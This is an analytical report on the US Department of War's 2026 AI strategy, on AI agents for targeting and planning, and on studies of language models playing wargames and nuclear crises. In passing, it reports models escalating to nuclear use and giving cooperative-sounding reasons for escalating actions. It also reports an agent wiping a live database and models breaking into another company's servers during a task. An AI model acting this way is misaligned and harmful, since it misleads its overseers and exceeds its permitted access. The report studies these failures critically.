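On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which brought the department's AI policy into line with its purchasing. The memorandum commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force that experiments widely with commercial models and removes whatever slows their use (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda of that date, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

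Two of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" cover simulation and operational planning, the areas where wargaming had begun to use AI, though the strategy never mentions wargames.

| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
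| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation that exchanges results with developers and operating forces |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to all three million personnel |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A playbook for using AI agents in office work |

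Hegseth told the project leaders to show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the department's research chief. The intended users had to demonstrate each project within six months, by 9 July 2026. Every military department, combatant command and agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the seven.

The department's AI office, CDAO, oversees the work. In 2025 the department moved the office under the research chief, which some analysts warned could bury its AI efforts. But Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office concentrate on delivering tools.

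### Ender's Foundry

The name presumably comes from *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy wins a series of simulated battles and then learns that they were real. Hegseth gives the project one sentence in his memorandum, calling for better AI-enabled simulation and for "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". He doesn't define the loops. "Sim-dev" probably means that developers test a design in simulation, change it and test it again. "Sim-ops" probably means that the military uses results from exercises and operations to correct the simulation, then uses the simulation to find tactics.

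A sim-ops loop could improve the figure that everything in the strait game depended on, the 0.3 chance that a missile hits. Suppose the Navy fires 20 of these missiles in exercises and nine of them hit. A system that updates immediately would raise the figure to 0.45, and the chance that eight missiles disable the red destroyer would rise from about 45 to 78 per cent. But if the true chance were still 0.3, luck would produce nine or more hits about 11 per cent of the time. A fast loop needs a rule about how much evidence justifies a change, or it will give planners new figures that reflect only luck.

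The memorandum lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades" among the country's advantages over its rivals. U.S. forces spent much of that time fighting insurgents, who had no destroyers and could not jam a fleet's networks. The data may therefore be nearly useless for estimating losses in a war with China, though it may be excellent for finding a vehicle in drone video.

Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May that Ender's Foundry would help develop new tactics and improve how people and machines work together. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) named DARPA as a partner and live exercises as a source of data. The next day DARPA invited proposals for a programme that "implements Ender's Foundry" (DARPA, *DISCORD*). The programme is to build a "tactics engine" that combines live sensor data with detailed simulation and gives commanders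 a varied set of strategies instead of one best answer.

Variety has a sound basis in game theory. Suppose blue must send a convoy by a northern or a southern route, and red can guard only one of them. The convoy gets through 90 per cent of the time on an unguarded route and 20 per cent on a guarded one. If the software always recommends the northern route because it is slightly shorter, red will learn to guard it, and the convoy's chance of getting through will fall to 20 per cent. If blue tosses a coin to choose the route, the chance is 55 per cent whichever one red guards. Variety does not protect against an error that all the strategies share, such as a wrong figure for the convoy's fuel.

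DARPA also wants the engine to explain its results so that commanders can validate them, according to FedOps, a site that lists federal contract notices. Another listing, G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)*, divides the work into an "Asymmetric Advantage Engine", human-machine teaming and live experiments. An engine that only gives a commander options would be simulation under the joint definition, but the human-machine teaming could become a wargame if officers play against the engine.

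Proposals for DISCORD were due on 9 July 2026, the day by which Hegseth had wanted users to demonstrate Ender's Foundry. Another part of Ender's Foundry may have met that deadline, but DISCORD could not have. DISCORD will have two one-year phases, so it should run until at least the summer of 2028.

### Agent Network

Agent Network is meant to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The project therefore covers both the kind of planning Thunderforge was built for and decisions about individual targets. Planning a campaign can take months, but there may be only minutes to strike a mobile missile launcher before it goes out of view.

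MeriTalk reported that the department launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the deadline. According to the official announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, CDAO leads the project, working with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The announcement names two contractors: Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, the command-and-control software in which the agents will work, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating them. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds".

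The announcement is mostly about targeting. A tool for Indo-Pacific Command that CDAO supports with money and technical help may be more relevant to planning. Stanley calls it the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool and says it deals with supply and risk, which would include problems like the unescorted tanker.

In January the Department of War promised every project "a single accountable leader", but the launch announcement names only an office. Neither the announcement nor Stanley's testimony gives the cost of Agent Network or Ender's Foundry, or any measure of how good their results are.

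Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) describes a theoretical reason to doubt such agents. A language model does a limited amount of computing for each token (a word or part of a word), no matter how hard the question is. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that a model must therefore fail when a task needs more computing than the model can do while producing its answer.

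The argument is right about a model working alone, but an agent can pass the hard part to another program. For example, there are about 95 trillion ways to assign 20 ships to five tasks. No model could compare them all in writing, but planning software can search them efficiently. Models have also become far more capable since Sikka wrote. A staff officer can usefully ask whether the agent ran the planning software or only wrote as if it had.

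Supervising the agents may be harder than making them work. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge. Stanley reported that GenAI.mil had already deployed more than 60,000 agents, some of which answer questions about the law of armed conflict. Reviewing each for one hour would take one person about 30 working years. The platform had more than 1.2 million users, and CDAO had trained just over 30,000 people, or about one for every 40 users.

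### What the strategy says about games, people and testing

Work's memorandum of February 2015 was about wargaming and did not mention AI. Hegseth's memorandum orders that exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous capabilities be referred to the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who may adjust their funding. It does not mention wargaming, but wargaming is a form of experimentation, so the order could affect many games as well as field trials.

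Work's former commission sought much the same result in 2020 by proposing extra money for events that included AI, whereas the 2026 order puts events that leave it out at risk. A game about how a staff copes after losing its networks, as the blue team did in October 2020, might need no AI, but its sponsor now has a reason to add some. The memorandum does not define "meaningfully", so much depends on how reviewers interpret it. A sensible reviewer would accept a game in which the blue team loses its AI while the red team keeps its own.

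The 2026 strategy has no passage about military schools, although Work's memorandum had one. It directs each part of the department to plan how it will hire and develop people with AI skills, and calls for its expectations to become "AI fitness standards" for the force. An officer could meet such a standard by using the tools well without ever having practised making decisions against a thinking opponent.

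Hegseth's strategy also does not discuss human judgement or specify which decisions people should keep, in a game or in war. Work wanted red teams in 2015, and he and Selva insisted that people make the decisions in a wargame. The Agent Network announcement partly fills the gap in the strategy, with promises that commanders will remain "in charge of every decision" and that the project will undergo rigorous testing. But those promises cover only one project, and an announcement has less authority than a signed order.

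The Department of War memorandum treats testing mainly as an obstacle. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also ordered CDAO to write criteria for robust experiments with AI and to measure how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Those measures will largely determine future funding. Heavy use is a poor sign of quality in a planning tool, since a staff may rely on it every day for a war plan that nobody carries out.

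In the strategy, Hegseth also tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the aims its developers intend, but in an official memorandum it could equally mean agreement between offices. If Hegseth meant it in the AI research sense, he was accepting that some military AI would behave in unintended ways.

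The strategy's passage on "Responsible AI" requires models without "ideological 'tuning'" or supplier limits on lawful military uses, and it directs CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line. The passage does not mention the ethical principles of 2020, under which users must be able to understand and audit an AI. However, the strategy does not cancel those principles, and the June announcement still refers to ethical obligations.

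Another order requires the latest commercial models to be deployed to the forces within 30 days of public release. A major wargame takes about nine months to prepare, so the model that adjudicates or plays the adversary could change several times between the first rehearsal and the game. Organisers would have to keep one version throughout, which the order seems to discourage, or repeat their tests after every change.

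Higher policy and legislation add little on these points. Stanley presents the AI strategy as serving four aims of the 2026 National Defense Strategy: defending the homeland, deterring China, strengthening alliances and expanding the defence industry. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, reports that the committee versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directed the department to adopt commercial AI, develop rules to govern it and set up teams to assess models. The institute relates these general provisions to force design, so they could affect AI in wargames indirectly. Congress had not passed the 2027 act when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the weapons budget in mid-2026.

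### Maven in Operation Epic Fury

The clearest case of a language model supporting a real command came in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System.

When Maven began in 2017, intelligence analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video, and the project's engineers built software to alert them when something of interest appeared. The engineers then found that good detection was of little use to an analyst who had to move between eight unconnected screens, so they worked alongside users to rebuild the whole process. By May 2026, more than 50,000 people used the system, from forward units to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president.

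Stanley told Congress that Maven and the department's data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims may concern different steps, but he doesn't define either. He also doesn't mention Claude, so his figures don't show how much the language model contributed.

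The figures measure speed and volume, and Stanley gave no error rate or comparison with what analysts would have achieved using older methods. If 1 per cent of 13,000 targets were wrong, for example because a building had changed hands, forces would have struck 130 wrong targets. Stanley nevertheless said the question was no longer whether the technology worked but how to extend it to more than three million users.

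Maven was used in Iran for decision support rather than wargaming, since a list of targets does not include the enemy's response. Iran responded with drones and missiles that hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A red player asked to defeat an AI-dependent force might well have thought of attacking data centres. Such attacks are therefore a good subject for a wargame about Agent Network, which will also depend on computing power that an enemy can target.

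The operation has also left the department with records it could use to test its simulations. Analysts could compare the forecasts for 100 strikes with the actual results. They would learn less about targets the software missed, because nobody struck them and so no damage reports exist. The findings would probably also transfer poorly to China, which has far stronger defences than Iran.

The department is meanwhile replacing the language model involved, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's research chief, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how much they relied on the company. By September the department was about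 to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven will then use another model, so the department will have to establish again whatever Epic Fury proved about Maven with Claude.

### Speed and safeguards

"Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the strategy appeared, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Supporters of moving fast have a good argument from the department's past. Stanley recalled that older programmes kept users away from developers, and too often delivered equipment that was obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. A tool that reaches its users early can improve through their complaints. Delay can also get people hurt or killed, if a staff finds a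 missile launcher only after it has fired.

Maven is awkward evidence for moving quickly. By Stanley's account, it took seven years of work, which began with one well-defined task and put engineers beside the analysts. The strategy adopts the close contact with users, but it gave seven projects six months to reach a first demonstration, and most of those projects are much broader than watching video.

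Critics argue that the department is weakening its checks just as it gives AI more consequential work. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents and thinks highly of them, told Defense One about a company whose agent had wiped a live database. He said the danger was a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook" or a person responsible for the decision. Heidy Khlaaf's objection to Thunderforge, that human reviewers will not catch every mistake, is stronger when the options arrive within seconds.

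Some waivers would do little harm. If one command has already approved a program's security, a second full review by another may add months and find nothing. Waiving the requirement to keep a log would do more harm, because without a log nobody can work out later why an agent recommended a target. The Barrier Removal Board can grant both kinds of waiver unless a law prevents it, so a public list of its decisions would do more to settle the argument than the strategy's wording.

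If each monthly model update had a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, the chance of fielding at least one faulty model in a year without testing would be about 72 per cent. A test that caught four faults in five would reduce it to about 22 per cent. If the test took two weeks, forces would use the previous model for two weeks longer. That delay would rarely matter to a planning staff in peacetime, but it might in a war if the new model fixed a fault in the old one.

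### AI in the games of 2026

The most ambitious use of AI in a large analytic game was fairly cautious. The Naval War College held Global 21, the largest game in its history, for the commander of the Pacific Fleet. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days, according to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*. Adjudication relied mainly on modelling and simulation. People played the sides, and the staff tried AI tools for analysing the game while it was under way. No team of note-takers could read everything that 700 people write in 180 hours, and analysts could compare the software's findings with the notes afterwards.

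In October 2026 the Marine Corps announced the Mindgame tournament, in which people play online against an AI adversary. Marine Corps University planned to run it from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so the results are still some months away. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. Harper reported that the scenarios involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The announcement describes the tournament as a step towards bringing "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, into wargaming.

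The players use Command Professional Edition, commercial software that simulates military engagements from the end of the Second World War onwards. The company Strategy Robot built the computer opponent, which uses computational game theory instead of a script. Such a program looks for strategies that the other side cannot easily exploit, like the coin toss that protected blue's convoy, so it should be harder to outguess than a program that always attacks the tanker first. But a program that plays well under Command's rules may still behave very differently from a Chinese admiral.

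The university's usual tournament format is a good way to make the contest fair. According to Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup*, two human opponents play two games at the same time, and each player takes a different side in each game. Suppose a scenario favours red, so that red wins 60 per cent of games between equally good players. An AI that was only as good as the humans would win 60 per cent of its games if it always played red, and so would look better than them. If it played both sides equally often, it would win half.

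After each game, players can question a language model that has access to the game data and is supposed to show them their strengths and weaknesses. Its answer might be that a player's carrier sank because the scouting drones took off too late, which sounds convincing even if it is false. The player could check by replaying the position with and without an earlier launch. The same test would expose a false explanation from an AI player.

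The university would need more than tournament results to show that the players learned anything, because players may do better in March than in December only because they have discovered the AI's habits. It could measure learning better by having them play unfamiliar human players before and after the tournament, especially if a similar group that had not faced the AI played the same matches.

The Air Force wants AI on both sides of its games. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools for exploring blue's concepts and courses of action "apply equally well" to red. A program can search red's possible moves just as it searches blue's, but the Air Force has better evidence about blue. It knows how much fuel its own tankers carry and how its own commanders have trained, and has to estimate both for China.

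Niewood also suggested that AI might help represent the fog of war, the confusion and missing information that commanders face. He said the Air Force does not know how to include it in games, even for blue. According to Losey, Niewood proposed building "personas of commanders and operators". A persona is a language model or other program set up to decide as a particular kind of person would, such as a cautious captain who has lost contact with headquarters. Simulations can already withhold information from a player, and personas would represent how people react to not having it, which is harder.

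The Air Force could check a blue persona against real officers. Suppose 40 captains face the same ambiguous radar contact, and 24 withdraw while 16 hold their position. If the persona withdraws in 38 of 40 runs, it is much too uniform, and a game that used it would understate the chance that a captain stays and fights.

A red persona is harder to check, because China has not recently fought a major war that Americans could observe. David Deptula, a retired general at the institute where Niewood spoke, thought this lack of evidence was why simulating Chinese decisions would be valuable. Niewood said that adversaries may think differently and may place different limits on their own AI, and that the Air Force was working with intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use it. Those agencies already supply most of the experts who play red, so a persona built on their advice would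 reproduce any misunderstandings they have.

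## Tests of language models as wargame players

Since at least 2024, researchers have tested something like Niewood's personas by having language models play national leaders or their advisers in simulated crises.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulated crisis and summarised the results in a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In each game, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight copies of a model each ran a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 set actions. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear use. The only model without safety training based on human feedback was the most aggressive and erratic. Newer models also use nuclear weapons in some games.

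### Games between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns, and both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models had 30 possible actions, described only in words. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450.

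Claude crossed the 450 mark in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of all games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the game occasionally replaced a move with a harsher one. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 actions.

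GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 mark in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenario's other features. A deadline also changes what a player can lose, because a model about to be beaten on the last turn risks nothing by launching, whereas a real leader would have to live with the consequences.

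Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results but did not get them at first. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could propose any move. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game escalated to nuclear use.

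League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Suppose they ran each one three times, and nuclear weapons were used in every run of the last version and none of the second. If the new objective had made no difference, all three nuclear games would still fall in the last version by chance one time in 20. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, as the two analysts argue. Neither they nor Payne had people play the same games, so nobody knows how often human players would have used nuclear weapons.

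### One decision, asked many times

Other researchers ask a model for a single decision, which makes it practical to repeat the question and change one detail at a time. These tests are less like wargames because no opponent responds.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) described to nine models a board game between two countries, Alpha and Beta, in which only Alpha has nuclear weapons. After nine rounds, the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last, choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win and that Beta could not retaliate. A launch guarantees victory, so under the rules it is always the best move. Each model faced each situation 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five models chose a launch.

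| Model | Alpha losing (English) | Sides level (English) | Alpha winning (English) | Alpha winning (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 | 0 |

In English, Claude Opus launched only when Alpha would otherwise lose. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when Alpha would have won without launching. Because Touchent asked for victory and made launching risk-free, the test measures willingness to follow an instruction as much as aggression.

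*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models on a far larger set of questions, based on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Each model answered each version of a scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear use alone accounted for less than 2 per cent.

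The models' answers also varied between runs. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in almost every one of Touchent's runs, used nuclear weapons in about two-thirds of Payne's games and hardly ever chose nuclear use in the benchmark. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rates per turn and rates per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would add up to about 28 per cent over a game. The rest must come largely from differences in test design, so GPT-5.2 has no single rate of nuclear use.

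### Models and people in the same crisis

Fewer studies compare models with human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with graduate students in the United States who had already played the same four crisis simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models received the same briefings and lists of actions as the students. They picked the students' action between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second.

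Each decision had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models matched them about as often as a random player would. A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, so the low match rate does not prove that the models played badly. Solopova and colleagues do not report a comparison between groups of students.

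Each action was also rated for severity on a six-step scale. Severity rose in the second round for both the students and the models, with the students around the middle of the range. But the models' written reasons stressed cooperation and stability, so a reader relying on them would have missed the escalation.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a single game run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries. The game had five turns covering about 24 hours. It began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The institute measured escalation by expert judgement instead of a score, asking the attachés and outside specialists whether the AI had behaved like Russia.

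The AI, playing Russia, was a difficult opponent for the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. But the specialists found the AI's Russia too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, and it proposed an Arctic environmental conference that served no evident purpose.

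ChatGPT's caution clearly came from the institute's instructions, which included a penalty for escalation based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The instructions gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe how he takes risks. Wolfe proposes adding a profile of the leader that can override the model's usual caution. That would probably make the play more realistic, but if the designers write a taste for sudden threats into the profile, the model's threats would not be evidence of how Russia behaves.

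### Why models escalate, or seem to

Experiments have isolated the wording of the prompt better than any other cause. Touchent told Claude Sonnet, in an otherwise identical English prompt, to do all its analysis in a particular language. When Alpha was already winning, telling the model to use English more than doubled the share of runs in which it launched, from 40 per cent with no language instruction to 93 per cent. When told to use Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent.

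Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects when they added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five. Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference need not be a fault, because the two countries have different nuclear policies.

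*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar result for less violent moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after wording that primed them for coercion, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. The measure of escalation included economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as well as military moves, so it can't be compared with a rate of nuclear use.

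The aim of a game and the way it rewards players probably matter a great deal. Giving Red a new objective changed League and Dawson's game. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus launched only when Alpha needed to launch to win. This is the firmest of the three results, because only the balance between the two sides changed and each situation had 30 runs. In Wolfe's game, ChatGPT escalated little under a penalty for escalation, but Wolfe had no second game without the penalty for comparison.

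Jensen and colleagues partly tested the effect of the menu of actions by rerunning a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers on escalation. Across all four subjects they chose it 40 times, and in 28 of those cases at least one expert thought the model's alternative was close to its usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. A short menu therefore distorts the results somewhat but does not explain most of the nuclear answers. A lack of peaceful options does not explain the escalation by Payne's models either, since they had eight concessions available and never chose one.

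Panda and Reddie blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has a similar explanation. According to the technology news site The Decoder, her team thinks writers dwell on conflicts and rarely cover peaceful outcomes in detail.

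This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would require training two otherwise identical models on different collections of text. Training text cannot be the whole explanation, because it stayed the same while League and Dawson's players went from compromise to nuclear war. It may shape what a model does once someone tells it to win. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, so Touchent's Japanese results fit that idea but do not prove it.

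The models also have nothing at stake, which may make escalation easier but is not enough to cause it. Claude Sonnet had no more at stake in Japanese than in English, yet in Japanese it never launched when Alpha was winning. No experiment can give a model a real stake, since a sentence about millions of deaths only adds words to the prompt, but human players don't face the consequences of a simulated war either.

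League and Dawson propose an experiment that would settle part of this question. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they receive a goal or set their own. A few hundred runs could cover the four resulting versions of the game. If, for example, players who set their own goals used nuclear weapons in 10 per cent of games with free moves and 15 per cent with a menu, while players with an assigned goal did so in 65 and 70 per cent, the goal would be the main cause and the menu a minor one. If the rate jumped only when players had both a menu and an assigned goal, the effect would depend on the combination, which neither Payne's design nor League and Dawson's could have revealed.

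### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Schneider bases her objection to AI players on experiments. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, referring to an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), she and her colleagues compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The human and simulated teams responded similarly overall, but individual actions differed significantly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results, so such a model would be useless for studying how a leader's character affects a crisis.

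Both the remark and the study concern older models. In the notes to the September 2026 podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) still describe AI models as turning to escalation when the stakes become open-ended. League and Dawson's first two games, published the same month, are a small counterexample. The personality test should also be repeated with current models.

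Cohen objects in principle to using models as players, so better models would not satisfy her. A human player may hold a grudge against the organiser, prefer to work with certain colleagues, or forget something important halfway through, and real decisions go wrong in the same ways. People play with survival in mind, whereas a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Cohen also doubts that a model would keep a secret when its role required it, and points out that OpenAI models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, while attempting a task.

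Panda and Reddie add that a game between models yields data about models rather than people. An analyst can learn which intelligence reports a tired staff will ignore only by observing such a staff. Work and Selva made a similar case for human players in 2015.

Defenders of AI players reply that human games are a poor standard. League and Dawson note that players' backgrounds and moods vary in ways no designer can control, and that games push people to act when real leaders might wait. Few sponsors can afford to repeat a game often enough for these quirks to average out. With AI players, a team can run hundreds of games in hours and give every player the same background. League and Dawson also expect teams of people and AI to make real decisions in future, so they want the definition of a wargame to include non-human decision-makers.

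*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) argues, more modestly, that games between models can suggest hypotheses and challenge theories but cannot replace history or experiments with people. A model used this way does not have to predict what anyone will do. Suppose a red cell thinks of five ways to answer blue's move into the strait, and a model run 20 times produces three more, including an attack on the tanker. Those three are worth examining even if no Chinese admiral would choose them. But if the model proposed the attack in 12 of the 20 runs, that would not mean a real attack was 60 per cent likely.

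There is some evidence that models widen the range of options players consider. In April 2025 the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with the intelligence agencies, gave six human players AI assistants in a game about a fictional crisis. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) report that three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so the figure probably means three out of four people. The survey did not cover whether the new ideas were any good.

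Cohen's argument is strongest when the human players are the subject of the game. If the Navy wants to know how the Pacific Fleet's staff would cope with losing its networks, no model can substitute for the staff. Her argument is weaker for the red side, because an American contractor playing a Chinese admiral does not share the admiral's grudges either. The evidence supports using a language model as red to make blue's players argue and choose, as the attachés did, but it does not yet support treating the model's moves as a forecast of what Moscow or Beijing would do. The results are also specific to the model versions tested. The crisis studies that name their models test nothing later than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

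### The other four jobs

A model that plays Putin badly may still be good at other work, such as preparing scenarios, which is the use Panda and Reddie recommend most strongly. They suggest having models draft updates between turns, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and look for contradictions before the game starts. In the CIA's game, a model filled in plausible details about invented countries from very little background. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of invention a benefit in wargaming, which is fair for an imaginary country but not for facts such as the range of a real missile. None of these studies compared scenarios written by a model with those of an experienced designer, so the case for using models this way rests mostly on practitioners' judgement.

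Researchers have better measurements for adjudication. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein 2026) had two models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rule on 378 player actions from nine games. Each ruling set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach, and Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did. Running a model again changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number by itself. Swapping one model for the other added only about 3 percentage points, so an adjudicator's freedom seems to matter more than which company made it.

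One of the published findings from these games depended on 15 rulings. If each has a 4 per cent chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will change is about 46 per cent. At 15 per cent each, it is about 91 per cent. Totals can hide changes to individual rulings. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out.

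Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, so a consistent adjudicator could still make the same errors each time. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre found in its first trial with human players that AI was good at teaching the rules but less reliable at carrying them out. Together, these results support giving a model a rulebook, limiting how far it may depart from the rules and having a person review the rulings on which a finding depends.

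Language models seem well suited to recording and analysing wargames. *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*, from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes its research with the engineering firm Frazer-Nash on using models to summarise the large amounts of data that games produce. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of a related skill, gives some reason for care. In it, 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, had to write mission analyses from packets of ten to twelve planning documents. In a mission analysis, a staff sets out its tasks, limits and risks before it considers any course of action. Military planners had listed 1,257 points that the analyses should get right across ten scenarios.

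The best model got 62 per cent of the points right. On average, the models included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright and 33 per cent of those that they had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, the packet named seven partner governments, but the model wrote "willing regional partners". Each analysis also contained about four of the mistakes that the planners had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

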